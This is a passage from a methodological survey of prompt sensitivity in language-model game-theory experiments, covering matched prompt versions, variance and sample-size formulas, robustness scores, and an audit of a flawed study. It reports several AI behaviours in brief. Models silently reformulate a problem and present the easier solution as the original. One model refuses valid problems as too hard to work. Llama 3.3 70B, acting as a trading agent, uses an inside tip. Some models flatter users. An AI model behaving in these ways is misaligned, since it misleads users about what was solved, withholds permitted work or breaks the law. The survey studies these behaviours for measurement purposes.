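A model that rejects many problems is not always detecting flaws either. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 flawed problems, but it also rejected 14 of the valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Without the valid versions, this refusal to do the work could have been mistaken for detection. Among models of middling ability, skill at solving the problems did not reliably predict detection. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed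 problems and Opus 4.8 rejected only 7.

Opus 5's results also changed greatly between runs. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three runs, then only 12 in a run that began about a day later with the same prompts. Offering "flawed" as a status raised that to 30. Yang and Wang could not determine whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its results normally vary more than they did in the first three runs. Sonnet 5.5 stayed between 27 and 29 over the same period.

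### Repairing what was not broken

A model may also change a problem that was stated correctly. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, call this silent problem reformulation. The model solves a related but easier problem and presents the result as a solution to the original. Their example comes from First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own research. One question concerned "interpolation" versions of two kinds of polynomial. In some runs, the model replaced them with the ordinary versions and solved a problem that mathematicians had already solved.

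The question gave no reason to make this correction. GPT-4o did something similar when it filled in half of Ong's consistent matrix from the usual prisoner's dilemma. A model that turns an unfamiliar game into a famous one may therefore be replacing a problem that is difficult for it. An experimenter who sees this only in faulty prompts could easily mistake it for helpful repair.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee do not estimate how often silent reformulation occurs. They audited eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash for other failures, namely invented citations and unsupported claims. They say that neither tool they built for the audit can detect a reformulated problem, because every citation and step in the proof may still be sound. The check is easier for games because the experimenter can compare the payoffs in the model's reasoning with those in the prompt.

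### A direct test on games

An experiment on game prompts would need matched versions, like those in the engineering study. The versions in the next table use the same two players, actions and numbers, and differ only in which player gets the 5.

| Version | Prose gives the 5 to | Table gives the 5 to | Conflict to report | Choice that fits the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Lone defector | Lone defector | No | Defect |
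| Deliberately altered | Lone cooperator | Lone cooperator | No | Cooperate |
| Mistyped | Nobody (the prose leaves it to the table) | Lone cooperator | No | Cooperate |
| Contradictory, unusual table | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Yes | Depends on which is right |
| Contradictory, unusual prose | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Yes | Depends on which is right |

The mistyped version is what results when a writer accidentally puts Column's payoffs first and describes them nowhere else. It is a coherent game, and a model cannot prove that the writer made a mistake. The best reply is to cooperate and perhaps note that the payoffs are the reverse of those in the usual dilemma.

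Each reply should receive two scores. The first records whether the reply detects the error. To count as a detection, the reply must point out that the prose and the table give the 5 to different players. A general suggestion to double-check the numbers does not count. A claim that the consistent version or the deliberately altered version contradicts itself is a false alarm. The second score records the final choice as "cooperate", "defect", an answer for each reading, or no choice. The reply format has to allow all four, and the experimenter should score the complete reply as well as any field that software would read.

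Keeping the scores separate matters because two models might always answer "defect" to the prompt with the unusual table, even though one explains the conflict every time and the other never mentions it. The two contradictory versions also help to explain a choice when the model doesn't mention the conflict. A model that follows the table over the prose will cooperate when the table is unusual and defect when the prose is unusual, while one that follows the prose will do the reverse. A model that defects in both is probably restoring or recalling the textbook game, and its answers to the deliberately altered version should show the same tendency. Repeating the test with X and Y in place of "cooperate" and "defect" would show how much of that tendency comes from the familiar words.

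A useful combined measure is the share of matched pairs in which the model reports the conflict in the contradictory version and answers the consistent version correctly without reporting a conflict. A model that objects to everything or to nothing would score poorly.

### When literal reading and repair conflict

A mistyped prompt and a deliberately altered one can be identical if each contains only the unusual table and a question. A student who copied an exercise carelessly wants the answer to the ordinary dilemma, while an experimenter who reversed the payoffs to test reading wants the answer to the reversed one. A model that corrects likely typing errors will fail the experimenter's test, and one that reads literally will mislead the student. Better reasoning about the game cannot resolve this conflict, because the prompt doesn't show what the writer intended.

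A simple calculation shows how much a model could gain by mentioning its doubt. Let t be the probability that the unusual payoffs are a slip, L the cost of answering the wrong game, and k the cost to the reader of an extra sentence that gives the other answer. Literal reading has an expected cost of tL, silent repair has an expected cost of (1 − t)L, and open repair costs k. Open repair is therefore best when

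k < tL and k < (1 − t)L.

If answering the wrong game is ten times as bad as reading an extra sentence, this holds whenever t is between 0.1 and 0.9, so a model should say nothing only when it is very sure what the writer meant. When only a single letter is allowed, the model cannot point out a possible mistake and has to choose the more likely reading. Most people who type a strange dilemma into a chatbot may well have made a mistake. If so, a model that chooses the right reading for them would look worse in experiments with altered games.

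Anthropic's published guidance leans towards the middle of this range. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It should look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. For example, if a programmer asks for help with one bug, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. The equivalent for a game would be to mention the conflicting 5 but not rewrite the table without the user's approval.

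Anthropic also wants Claude to follow unusual instructions from the businesses that deploy it if a legitimate reason is plausible, even when nobody states one. This reasoning extends fairly naturally to an odd payoff, though a payoff is not an instruction, because researchers often have reasons for strange payoffs and seldom explain them in the prompt.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) discusses an assistant that deletes every file when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. To avoid such misunderstandings, the assistant should consider which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 also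 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

In a small game, a model can easily check whether its answer depends on how it reads the prompt by solving the game under each reading. If the prose gives a lone defector 5 points and the table gives 50, the best choice in a single round is the same, so the model can answer and mention the discrepancy. In repeated play the difference matters, so the model should give both answers or ask which payoff is correct. The conflict over *who* gets the 5 points changes the answer even in a single round.

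A model should read a prompt literally when the prompt is coherent and shows no sign of a mistake, or when the writer has said that unusual payoffs are intentional. Experimenters who test altered games should include such a statement, because otherwise a wrong answer may come from a reasonable guess about what the writer meant. The statement may also make the model read the table more carefully, so it should appear in the unaltered version too. A model can harmlessly correct a misspelling such as "coperate" without mentioning it, because nobody could want the literal reading and the game is unaffected, but it should rarely do the same with a payoff.

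Open repair suits cases where the rest of the prompt gives good evidence about the mistake. If the prompt with the conflicting 5 also called the game a prisoner's dilemma, both the name and the prose would count against the table, and the model could reasonably recommend defecting as long as it explained why. Without the name, the evidence is evenly balanced, so the model should answer for each reading or ask which one the writer meant.

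Asking for clarification is most valuable when a wrong answer would be hard to undo, for example if the model is about to submit a real bid, but it requires someone who can reply. In an automated experiment nobody will, so the model should report the conflict in a field the software reads and, if the format allows, leave the choice blank. If it adds a warning in the prose but still fills in "defect", the experimenter's data will contain an ordinary defection.

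## Choosing versions, sample sizes and scores

If a model answers two versions of a game prompt differently, it may be sensitive to the wording, or its replies may vary from run to run. To tell which, an experimenter needs several versions, several replies to each and a few formulas.

### The procedure

The experimenter first fixes the game and the answer key by writing down the payoff matrix, the player's goal, the number of rounds and the best responses before prompting any model. If the only equilibrium is mixed, the key gives the rate at which to play each action instead of a single action.

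A useful set of prompt versions has a baseline, several changes that keep the game the same, at least one error that changes it and, if the experiment tests whether models notice errors, a contradictory statement. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires versions of a prompt to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. If a reworded version also limits the answer to a single letter where the baseline allowed a paragraph, the experimenter cannot tell which change mattered. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), for example, one edit raised cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma from 0 of 40 replies to 37 of 40, but it changed both wording and position, so the design cannot separate their effects.

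A language model can write the versions, but a person should check them. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions of benchmark tasks. Their annotator rejected 10 percent of the paraphrases for one benchmark and about 16 percent for another, and removing the bad ones hardly changed how the models ranked. Bad paraphrases matter more in games, since moving one payoff can change the correct answer. It is safer to have the model rewrite only the story and a program insert the payoffs.

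The experimenter then collects the same number of replies to each version, sending the prompts in shuffled order. If all the baseline replies came on Monday and all the reworded ones on Tuesday, a change in the model would look like an effect of wording. This can happen, as the sudden drop in Claude Opus 5's rejections of flawed engineering problems showed.

A program has to map each label back to the action it stood for before it compares rates. Otherwise, a model that always answers "F" looks stable even if F means "cooperate" in one version and "defect" in another. The experimenter should report invalid replies separately, because action rates leave them out. In a repeated game, moves within a match depend on one another, so the number of matches matters more than the number of moves.

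### Shift, spread and variance

Let pᵢ be the action rate in version i, p₀ the rate in the baseline, k the number of versions including the baseline, and n the number of valid replies to each. The simplest score is the shift from the baseline:

shiftᵢ = pᵢ − p₀.

The spread is the distance between the highest and the lowest rate:

spread = max pᵢ − min pᵢ.

This measure comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which applies it to accuracy and calls it performance spread.

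The third score estimates how much the true rates differ between versions after removing sampling noise. With p̄ as the average of the k rates, the observed variance between versions is

V = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²/(k − 1).

Noise alone would produce a variance of about

N = (1/k) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(n − 1).

The variance due to wording is V − N, or zero if the result is negative. Its square root is a standard deviation on the same scale as the rates.

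Here is an invented example with 40 replies to each of five versions.

| Version | Replies choosing "cooperate" | Rate | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0.50 | |
| Options in reverse order | 24 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Different letters | 16 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Dollars instead of points | 30 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Payoffs multiplied by ten | 10 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The average rate is 0.50, so V = (0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0625 + 0.0625)/4, or about 0.036. N is about 0.006. Subtracting N from V leaves about 0.031, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of about 0.175. This model's cooperation rate on a given version therefore typically differs from its average by 17 or 18 percentage points.

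The shifts add up to zero, so an experimenter who reported only the average shift would find no effect. Individual shifts are also noisy. A shift of 0.10 is less than one standard error here, while a shift of 0.25 is about 2.4 standard errors. If wording had no effect, testing all ten pairs of versions separately at the 5 percent level would still produce at least one false alarm nearly 30 percent of the time. A single chi-square test of whether all five rates are equal avoids this problem, and gives p ≈ 0.0001 in the example.

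The spread, 0.50 here, is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of versions tried. Even if the true rate were 50 percent in every version, the expected spread with 40 replies per version would be about 0.18 for five versions, 0.24 for ten and 0.34 for forty. Real differences between versions also make the spread grow as more are tried. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 prompt formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points in about 17 percent of their tasks. Spreads from different experiments are comparable only if the numbers of versions and replies are similar.

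Estimating N requires repeated replies. *Brittlebench* (2026) used one run for each item and prompt, so it treats its estimate of the variance due to prompts as an upper bound. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures noise and wording effects separately, using 10 repetitions of a single prompt for noise and 30 variants at temperature 0 for wording. Temperature 0 removes most of the noise, but it also exaggerates some differences. A model that chooses one of two actions 51 percent of the time in one version and 49 percent in another may reverse its answer completely at temperature 0.

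### More versions or more replies

For a general claim about a model's cooperation rate, the number of prompt versions usually matters more than the number of replies. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), which tests behavioural rules in simulated populations, calculates uncertainty due to wording as the standard deviation of the effects across wordings, divided by the square root of the number of wordings. For the rates in the invented example, this gives a standard error of 0.19/√5, or about 0.085. Treating all 200 replies as independent would give 0.035, making the average look far more precise than it is.

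Spreading the same 200 replies over 20 similar versions would cut the standard error to about 0.05. With five versions, it would stay at or above 0.078 no matter how many replies were collected. More versions also improve the estimate of sensitivity, because a standard deviation calculated from only five rates is imprecise. The standard 95 percent interval around the observed 0.19 runs from about 0.11 to above 0.5, the largest standard deviation possible for a rate.

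*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* tested 26 wordings of each rule. For the rule whose effect varied most, half of the wordings moved the outcome in the opposite direction, and effects ranged from −1.18 to +0.76 baseline standard deviations. A researcher who tested only one wording could have confidently reported an effect in either direction, depending on the wording chosen.

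### When the choice should move

After a game-changing error, a stable choice may be a mistake. The experimenter should first work out the change that the new matrix requires and then compare it with the change observed:

response = (observed change in action rate)/(required change).

A response of 1 means the model moved as far as the new payoffs require, 0 means it did not move, and a negative value means it moved the wrong way. If a misprint in a one-shot dilemma makes "cooperate" dominant instead of "defect", and the model is supposed to maximise its own payoff, the cooperation rate should rise from 0 to 1. In Ong's flipped game, with the game's name removed and a reasoning step included, GPT-4o's rate of "defect" rose from 0 to 0.35. It needed to reach 1, so the response was 0.35. Under the same conditions, Mistral-Nemo's rate rose from 0.10 to 0.15 and needed to reach 0.90, so its response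 was about 0.06.

The ratio is undefined if the required change is zero, as when a 50 replaces a 5 in a single round. In that case, the experimenter scores the error as a same-game change. The ratio is also unstable if the baseline rate of a flipped game is near one half, because the required change is then close to zero. Reporting both rates beside the ratio lets readers spot these cases.

### What 20 replies can show

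Ong's 20 replies for each condition are enough to detect large differences, such as GPT-4o's change from 0 to 7 "defect" replies out of 20. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the true rate were the same in both conditions. With 7 "defect" replies among 40, the probability that all 7 fall in one particular group of 20 is 77,520/18,643,560. Doubling this to allow for either group gives p ≈ 0.008.

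Whether a sample is large enough depends on the hypothesis. Mistral-Nemo's change from 2 of 20 to 3 of 20 gives p = 1, so these data provide no evidence that flipping the payoffs had any effect, though they cannot rule out a modest one. But the same 3 replies are strong evidence that the model did not follow the payoffs, because following them would have produced about 18 (comparing 3 of 20 with 18 of 20 gives p ≈ 0.000003).

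Ong also suggests that reasoning might make models rely more on presumptions. This suggestion is based on GPT-4o's results, which were 7 of 20 with reasoning and 14 of 20 without it (p ≈ 0.056). The difference is a reason to repeat the experiment with more replies, especially since the 24 conditions allow many comparisons.

A model that defects in 0 of 20 replies may still have a true defection rate above zero. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on that rate solves (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p is about 0.14. A model that defects in one game out of eight would produce 20 cooperative replies in a row about 7 percent of the time. Getting the bound below 5 percent takes 59 replies without a defection, and getting it below 1 percent takes 299.

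Smaller differences need many more replies. The approximate number for each version, with a two-sided 5 percent test and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, is

n ≈ 7.85[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

The next table uses a slightly more exact calculation.

| True rates in two versions | Replies needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | about 40 |
| 50% and 70% | about 95 |
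| 50% and 60% | about 390 |
| 85% and 95% | about 140 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many repetitions, which roughly quadruples the cost. An experimenter with a small budget should therefore decide which differences would matter and run only enough repetitions to detect those. Several hundred repetitions may cost very little when a short prompt gets a one-word reply, but long reasoning or matches of many rounds can make them expensive.

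### Behaviour in 40 descriptions of one problem

Action rates for a single matrix don't show whether a model's whole pattern of responses to payoffs stays the same after a rewording. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested this with seven economic games and decision problems. They wrote 40 textual environments for each, varying the story and style while keeping the actions and payoffs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts the offer or leaves both with nothing. A player might be called "Participant 365" in one environment and "Employee 47" or "Player A" in another.

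The researchers drew the payoffs at random many times and recorded the language model's choices. They fitted a linear regression to the choices from some of the environments, using only the payoffs as predictors. They fitted another regression to some of the choices from a held-out environment, and compared the two on the rest of the choices from that environment. If the language model's choices depended only on the payoffs, both regressions should make nearly the same predictions.

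To measure the difference, Dong and colleagues paired each prediction with the model's actual choice and calculated the total variation distance between the two resulting distributions, P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = max |average of f under P − average of f under Q|,

where f can be any rule that gives a prediction-choice pair a score from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.2 means that no such score can differ by more than 0.2 on average. For a single yes-or-no action, the total variation distance between two versions is just the difference between their action rates.

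The average distance for GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two Llama 3.1 models was 0.349. It was lowest for choices between lotteries.

| Problem | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.052 |
| Beauty contest (guessing a number from what others will guess) | about 0.20 |
| Two-by-two matrix games | about 0.20 |
| Public goods | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | 0.480 |
| Dictator (dividing money with a passive recipient) | 0.525 |
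| Trust (sending money that the recipient may partly return) | 0.525 |

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. The distance fell by about 80 percent in the matrix games but rose by 21 percent in the ultimatum game. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can lead a model to focus on the payoffs or can strengthen ideas from the story, such as fairness. DeepSeek-R1, which they tested on only three problems, had distances of 0.049 for lotteries and matrix games and 0.129 for the beauty contest.

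Total variation is a worst case over all possible scores, so the average of 0.349 does not mean that the models changed 35 percent of their choices. The researchers also sort predictions into bins, so a small difference can count as a complete one if it crosses the edge of a bin. When they added the environment to a regression that predicts choices from payoffs, the share of variation it explained rose by 0.076 without step-by-step reasoning and 0.034 with it, which suggests a smaller effect than total variation does. The regression measure can miss changes in how strongly a model responds to each payoff, so the two measures are best read together.

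Dong and colleagues give a short proof about alignment. If the evaluator's preferred behaviour is unique and depends only on the payoffs, a model that behaves differently in two environments with the same payoffs must depart from that behaviour in at least one of them. The argument is valid, but its condition is easier to accept for lotteries than for dividing money. Someone may reasonably want an assistant to treat an employee differently from an anonymous participant, and the distances are largest in the games where such considerations arise.

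### A robustness score for two stories

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, propose a score that reaches 1 when a model's action rates are identical under every description of a game. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average m:

JS(p, q) = ½KL(p, m) + ½KL(q, m).

Here KL(p, m) is the sum of p(a) log[p(a)/m(a)] over the actions a. The robustness score is

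R = 1 − (largest JS between any two descriptions)/log 2.

The researchers read cooperation rates from charts that Lorè and Heydari had published for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, rather than running any models themselves. The charts covered 300 runs for each combination of model, game and story. Of the five stories, the researchers kept a business meeting and a conversation between friends. They report an average robustness of 0.783 after shrinking every departure from perfect robustness by 30 percent. They present this reduction as a cautious stress test, not as an estimate of error in reading the charts. Without this reduction, the average would be 1 − 0.217/0.7, or about 0.69. The narrow interval they report, 0.774 to 0.790, accounts only for noise in the reconstructed counts, not for the choice of stories.

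Moderate shifts in cooperation barely lower the score. A change from 50 to 60 percent cooperation gives R ≈ 0.993, and a change from 25 to 75 percent still gives about 0.81. GPT-3.5's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 8.7 percent in the business story to 32.3 percent in the story about friends, which gives R ≈ 0.94. Because the formula takes the largest divergence, adding stories can lower the score but never raise it, so the score, like the spread, depends on the number of versions.

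Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out that a model can be robust and still ignore the payoffs. Their reconstructed rates can show this because the four games include Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating is the dominant strategy. A model that maximises its own payoff should defect in every prisoner's dilemma and cooperate in every Prisoner's Delight. The table gives each model's cooperation rates in those two games and its robustness over all four, without the 30 percent reduction.

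| Model | Business: dilemma, then Delight | Friends: dilemma, then Delight | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9%, 19% | 32%, 43% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 | 0%, 100% | 99%, 100% | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 | 3%, 86% | 91%, 100% | 0.62 |

GPT-3.5 had the highest robustness and responded least to the payoffs in the business story. GPT-4 followed the payoffs perfectly in that story, but among friends it cooperated almost regardless of them. Its robustness of 0.50 averages scores near 0 in two games and near 1 in the other two. The friends in the prompt were also aiming for compromise, which could reasonably suggest a different goal, so not all the low scores are errors.

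### Where testing with many prompts came from

Researchers suspected early on that conclusions from a single prompt were fragile. Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023) found in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs’ Decision-Making Capabilities* that the results of three OpenAI models on a decision task from psychology varied with the prompt and the temperature. Sclar et al. and Mizrahi et al. addressed the concern by developing methods for testing many prompts.

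Sclar and colleagues varied only formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after a heading. On one classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 4 to 83 percent. Across 53 tasks, the gap between GPT-3.5's best and worst accuracy over 320 formats had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. When the researchers made two small changes in succession, accuracy rose twice or fell twice in only about a third of cases, as expected if the three accuracies came in random order. An experimenter therefore can't assume that two changes will have little effect together because each had little effect alone.

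Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, with 6.5 million test instances in their main evaluation. They argue that the right summary depends on its purpose. A developer who will use one fixed prompt cares about the highest accuracy among the versions, while someone who wants to describe the model should use the average. They combine these as

combined score = max × [1 − (max − average)].

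In a rhyming task, two models reached 74 percent with their best prompts but averaged 17 and 15 percent across prompts. Choosing the best prompt version makes sense for a task with a correct answer. When researchers measure how cooperative a model is, no version is best, and choosing the one with the highest cooperation rate would bias the result.

Changing the wording can also reverse comparisons between models. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes one bluffing game in three ways, with 10 games per model for each description. Claude Haiku bluffed at a rate of 0.58 or 0.59 in all three. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 0.08 with the original story, 0.67 with a formal description and 0.65 with bare payoffs. Haiku therefore bluffed far more often than GPT-4o-mini with the story, but slightly less often with the other two descriptions. In *MEMO* (2026), the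 models that ranked highest at a simple form of poker also changed across five prompt styles, which included a gladiator theme and a spy mission.

### Is the scoring to blame?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. When a question is reworded, a model may phrase the same correct answer differently, and a program that accepts only a particular string then marks it wrong. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching for two of their three benchmarks. Other programs compare the probabilities of the answer options, which may be a poor guide to what the model would have written.

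Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper gives the range under this scoring as 0.17, but 12 values with a standard deviation of 0.005 can differ by at most about 0.024, so this may be a typo for 0.017.) Among the four open models, the change in scoring also raised the average correlation between model rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

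Human annotators largely agreed with the AI judge. In samples from all six benchmarks, they gave 73 percent of questions the same verdict under all 12 templates. For the other 27 percent, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Total accuracy can stay steady if about as many answers become right as become wrong, but an experimenter who asks about one game matrix many times has no other questions to average out the changes.

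The objection is also weaker if the reply format is simple and every reply contains one clear action. Ong's prompts asked for the chosen word inside a marked field. Errors in reading that field would not readily explain why replies followed the payoffs when the options were called X and Y but not when they were called "cooperate" and "defect". If a program does misread replies, better rules may be enough to fix it. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues found that a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the AI judge's.

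An AI judge also needs a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 judge prompts for features such as length, sentence structure and the role assigned to the judge. None of these features consistently improved agreement between the judge models. Experimenters who need a judge should use the same judge prompt for every version they test and check a sample of the verdicts by hand.

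### Recent models

Rewording a factual question hardly changes the answers of the strongest recent models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked 20 such questions in three versions, one neutral and two with an irrelevant cue, and sampled 20 answers to each version. Every frontier model took the same position in all 60 answers on at least 17 of the questions. Models fine-tuned on narrow material were much less stable. The paper separates variation that depends on the wording from variation that remains when the wording is fixed, as the formulas for V and N do for action rates.

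Accuracy over a large benchmark can be similarly steady. *PoTRE* (2026), which proposes a way to organise a model's reasoning, reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.8, 40.1 and 41.4 percent on 2,500 difficult questions under three styles of instruction. The standard deviation is 0.85 points, compared with 0.37 for identical reruns. Wording therefore had a small effect beyond noise, though we can't tell from overall accuracy how many individual answers changed.

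Typing errors still do more damage. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard mistakes lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop among the frontier configurations tested. Accuracy fell most on arithmetic word problems. Each task had only 100 questions, but the result is a reason not to assume that more reasoning will make up for typing errors in a prompt.

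Choices that depend on values or goals can also be sensitive to details that look irrelevant. In a test of whether a model acting as a trading agent would use an inside tip, Llama 3.3 70B broke the law in 43 percent of runs when its firm was called Meridian Partners and 88 percent when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. With two other names, the rates were 53 and 77 percent. Each name had 300 runs, so noise explains very little of the variation, and the formula for V − N gives a standard deviation of about 21 points across the four names. The GPT and Claude models refused under every wording, so they were stable in this scenario, but they might still be sensitive to wording in a closer decision.

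A broader check of honesty, persuasion and flattery in 14 models produced much less consistent results. It used 26 kinds of rephrasing but only two or three base prompts for each test, and ran each rephrased prompt four times. For a yes-or-no outcome with a true rate of 50 percent, four replies give a standard error of 25 percentage points, so a confusing pattern was likely even if some rephrasings had real effects. In the flattery test, nearly all the models' answers varied more between rephrasings than between repeats of the same prompt. Describing the situation as hypothetical increased flattery most consistently, particularly among the less capable models.

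## Checking the experiment for its own errors

A larger sample cannot average out errors caused by a program that misreads replies, an answer key for a different game, or a mistake in the prompt template.

*Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) described 1,855 games played by seven language models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later audited this work, found several faults of this kind and published a corrected release, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. The bluffing rates given earlier for Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini come from the corrected release. Comparing the two releases shows how each fault affected the conclusions.

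### Empty replies that became moves

The experiment limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Some models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, reason at length in text that the experimenter doesn't see, and this hidden reasoning often used up the limit before the answer began. The reply then came back empty, and the parser, the program that extracts a move from each reply, filled in a fixed move without flagging the problem.

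| Game | Move recorded for an empty reply | What the first release reported |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Kimi K2 timed its defections strategically |
| Strategic Claim (a bluffing game) | A claim that did not count as a bluff | Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini rarely bluffed |
| Say the Same Thing (two players try to pick the same word) | A filler such as "word" | All pairs of models coordinated about equally well |

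In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 78 percent of Kimi K2's replies were empty, and its recorded cooperation rate fell from 77 percent to 5 percent over the match. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) found that longer prompts lead to longer reasoning and so to more empty replies. The history in the prompt probably grew with each round, which would explain the decline.

The scoring method made this look like a discovery. Pechon-Elkins and Chun measured strategic skill with a parameter λ, which is 0 for a player who chooses at random and grows as the player favours higher payoffs more strongly. If defecting pays Δ more than cooperating in a single round, the model predicts

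P(defect) = 1/(1 + e^(−λΔ)).

In a prisoner's dilemma, Δ is always positive, so with λ at 0 or above, the predicted defection rate is at least one half. A player who mostly cooperates therefore gets λ = 0, the same score as someone tossing a coin. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 99.5 percent of the time and scored about 0, as did five other models. Kimi K2, with its invented defections, scored 1.10, and the first release suggested that the model's explicit reasoning might explain the score. The corrected release withdraws the score and the interpretation.

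In Strategic Claim, about 99.5 percent of Kimi K2's replies and 86 percent of GPT-5-mini's were empty. GPT-5-mini's recorded bluff rate was 12.7 percent, close to the 14 percent of its replies that had any content. If the empty replies were spread evenly over the rounds, GPT-5-mini bluffed in roughly nine out of ten of its non-empty replies when it had a low value. It may therefore have bluffed more often than any of the other six models, although its recorded rate made it appear cautious.

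In Say the Same Thing, more than 80 percent of the moves recorded for Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 were unusable. Players "agreed" on the filler "word" in 62 games, making it the second most common match. The ratings were also equal because the program gave both players the same score in every game, so every game was a draw and no model's rating could change.

A higher token limit helps but does not always prevent empty or incomplete replies. In a pilot for *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the limit before completing its answer in three of six calls. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026) allowed 32,768 tokens, and four DeepSeek runs were still empty. *The Copy Ceiling* first got 42 empty replies out of 234. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, it lost 1.8 to 5.4 percent of replies, depending on the condition.

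Cut-off replies are especially harmful in a comparison of wordings, because one wording may cause more of them than another. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) discarded a pilot in which 50 to 53 percent of answers were cut off when the prompt included extra context, compared with 38.6 percent when it did not. In one condition, the reported accuracy was 63.6 percent, but accuracy among complete answers was 82.9 percent. The paper also had to discard an AI judge's verdicts because 63.3 percent of the judge's 2,000 responses were cut off, even though the parser had extracted a verdict from them without any error.

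Leaving invalid replies out is better than inventing moves for them, but the remaining replies may be unrepresentative, since the missing ones tend to be those with the longest reasoning. Let e be the share of invalid replies and p the action rate among valid ones. If every reply had been complete, the action rate would have been somewhere between

(1 − e)p and (1 − e)p + e.

The width of this range is e. With 1 percent of replies missing, the uncertainty is one percentage point, but with 78 percent missing, as for Kimi K2, the data are almost useless for judging how the model plays. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) logged and excluded replies without a recognisable option, which made up less than 1 percent of replies for every model and game. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), where token limits cut off 65 percent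 of the replies on one benchmark, recommends a limit high enough to keep the share of cut-off replies below 5 percent.

### An answer key for another game

In Strategic Claim, each player privately receives a value from 1 to 6 and claims that value or a higher one. Each player also sets a threshold at which to challenge the other's claim. In the first release, a player who goes unchallenged scores the claimed value if honest and two points more than that if bluffing. When a bluff is challenged, the bluffer loses 4 points and the challenger gains 3. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points.

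The first release used a target bluff rate derived from these payoffs. Challenging breaks even when 3q = 2(1 − q), where q is the share of challenged claims that are bluffs, so q = 2/5. Pechon-Elkins and Chun proposed that players with values of 1, 2 and 3 bluff by claiming 6, with probabilities 2/7, 2/6 and 2/5 respectively. The average of these probabilities, 0.340, became the equilibrium bluff rate for players with a low value.

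They called the result approximate, but their own appendix shows that the approximation was poor. With those probabilities, bluffs make up 50.5 percent of the claims of 6, not 40 percent. Under the proposed strategy, players also challenge only claims of 5 or more, so a player with a value of 1 can claim 4 without risk and earn 6 points, compared with an average of −0.43 points from following the strategy. Because that player can gain more than 6 points by switching, the proposed strategies are not an equilibrium in any useful sense.

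The payoffs were also wrong, because the game program used different ones from those in the paper. In the game actually played, the equilibrium bluff rate for low values was 2/3, nearly double the original target.

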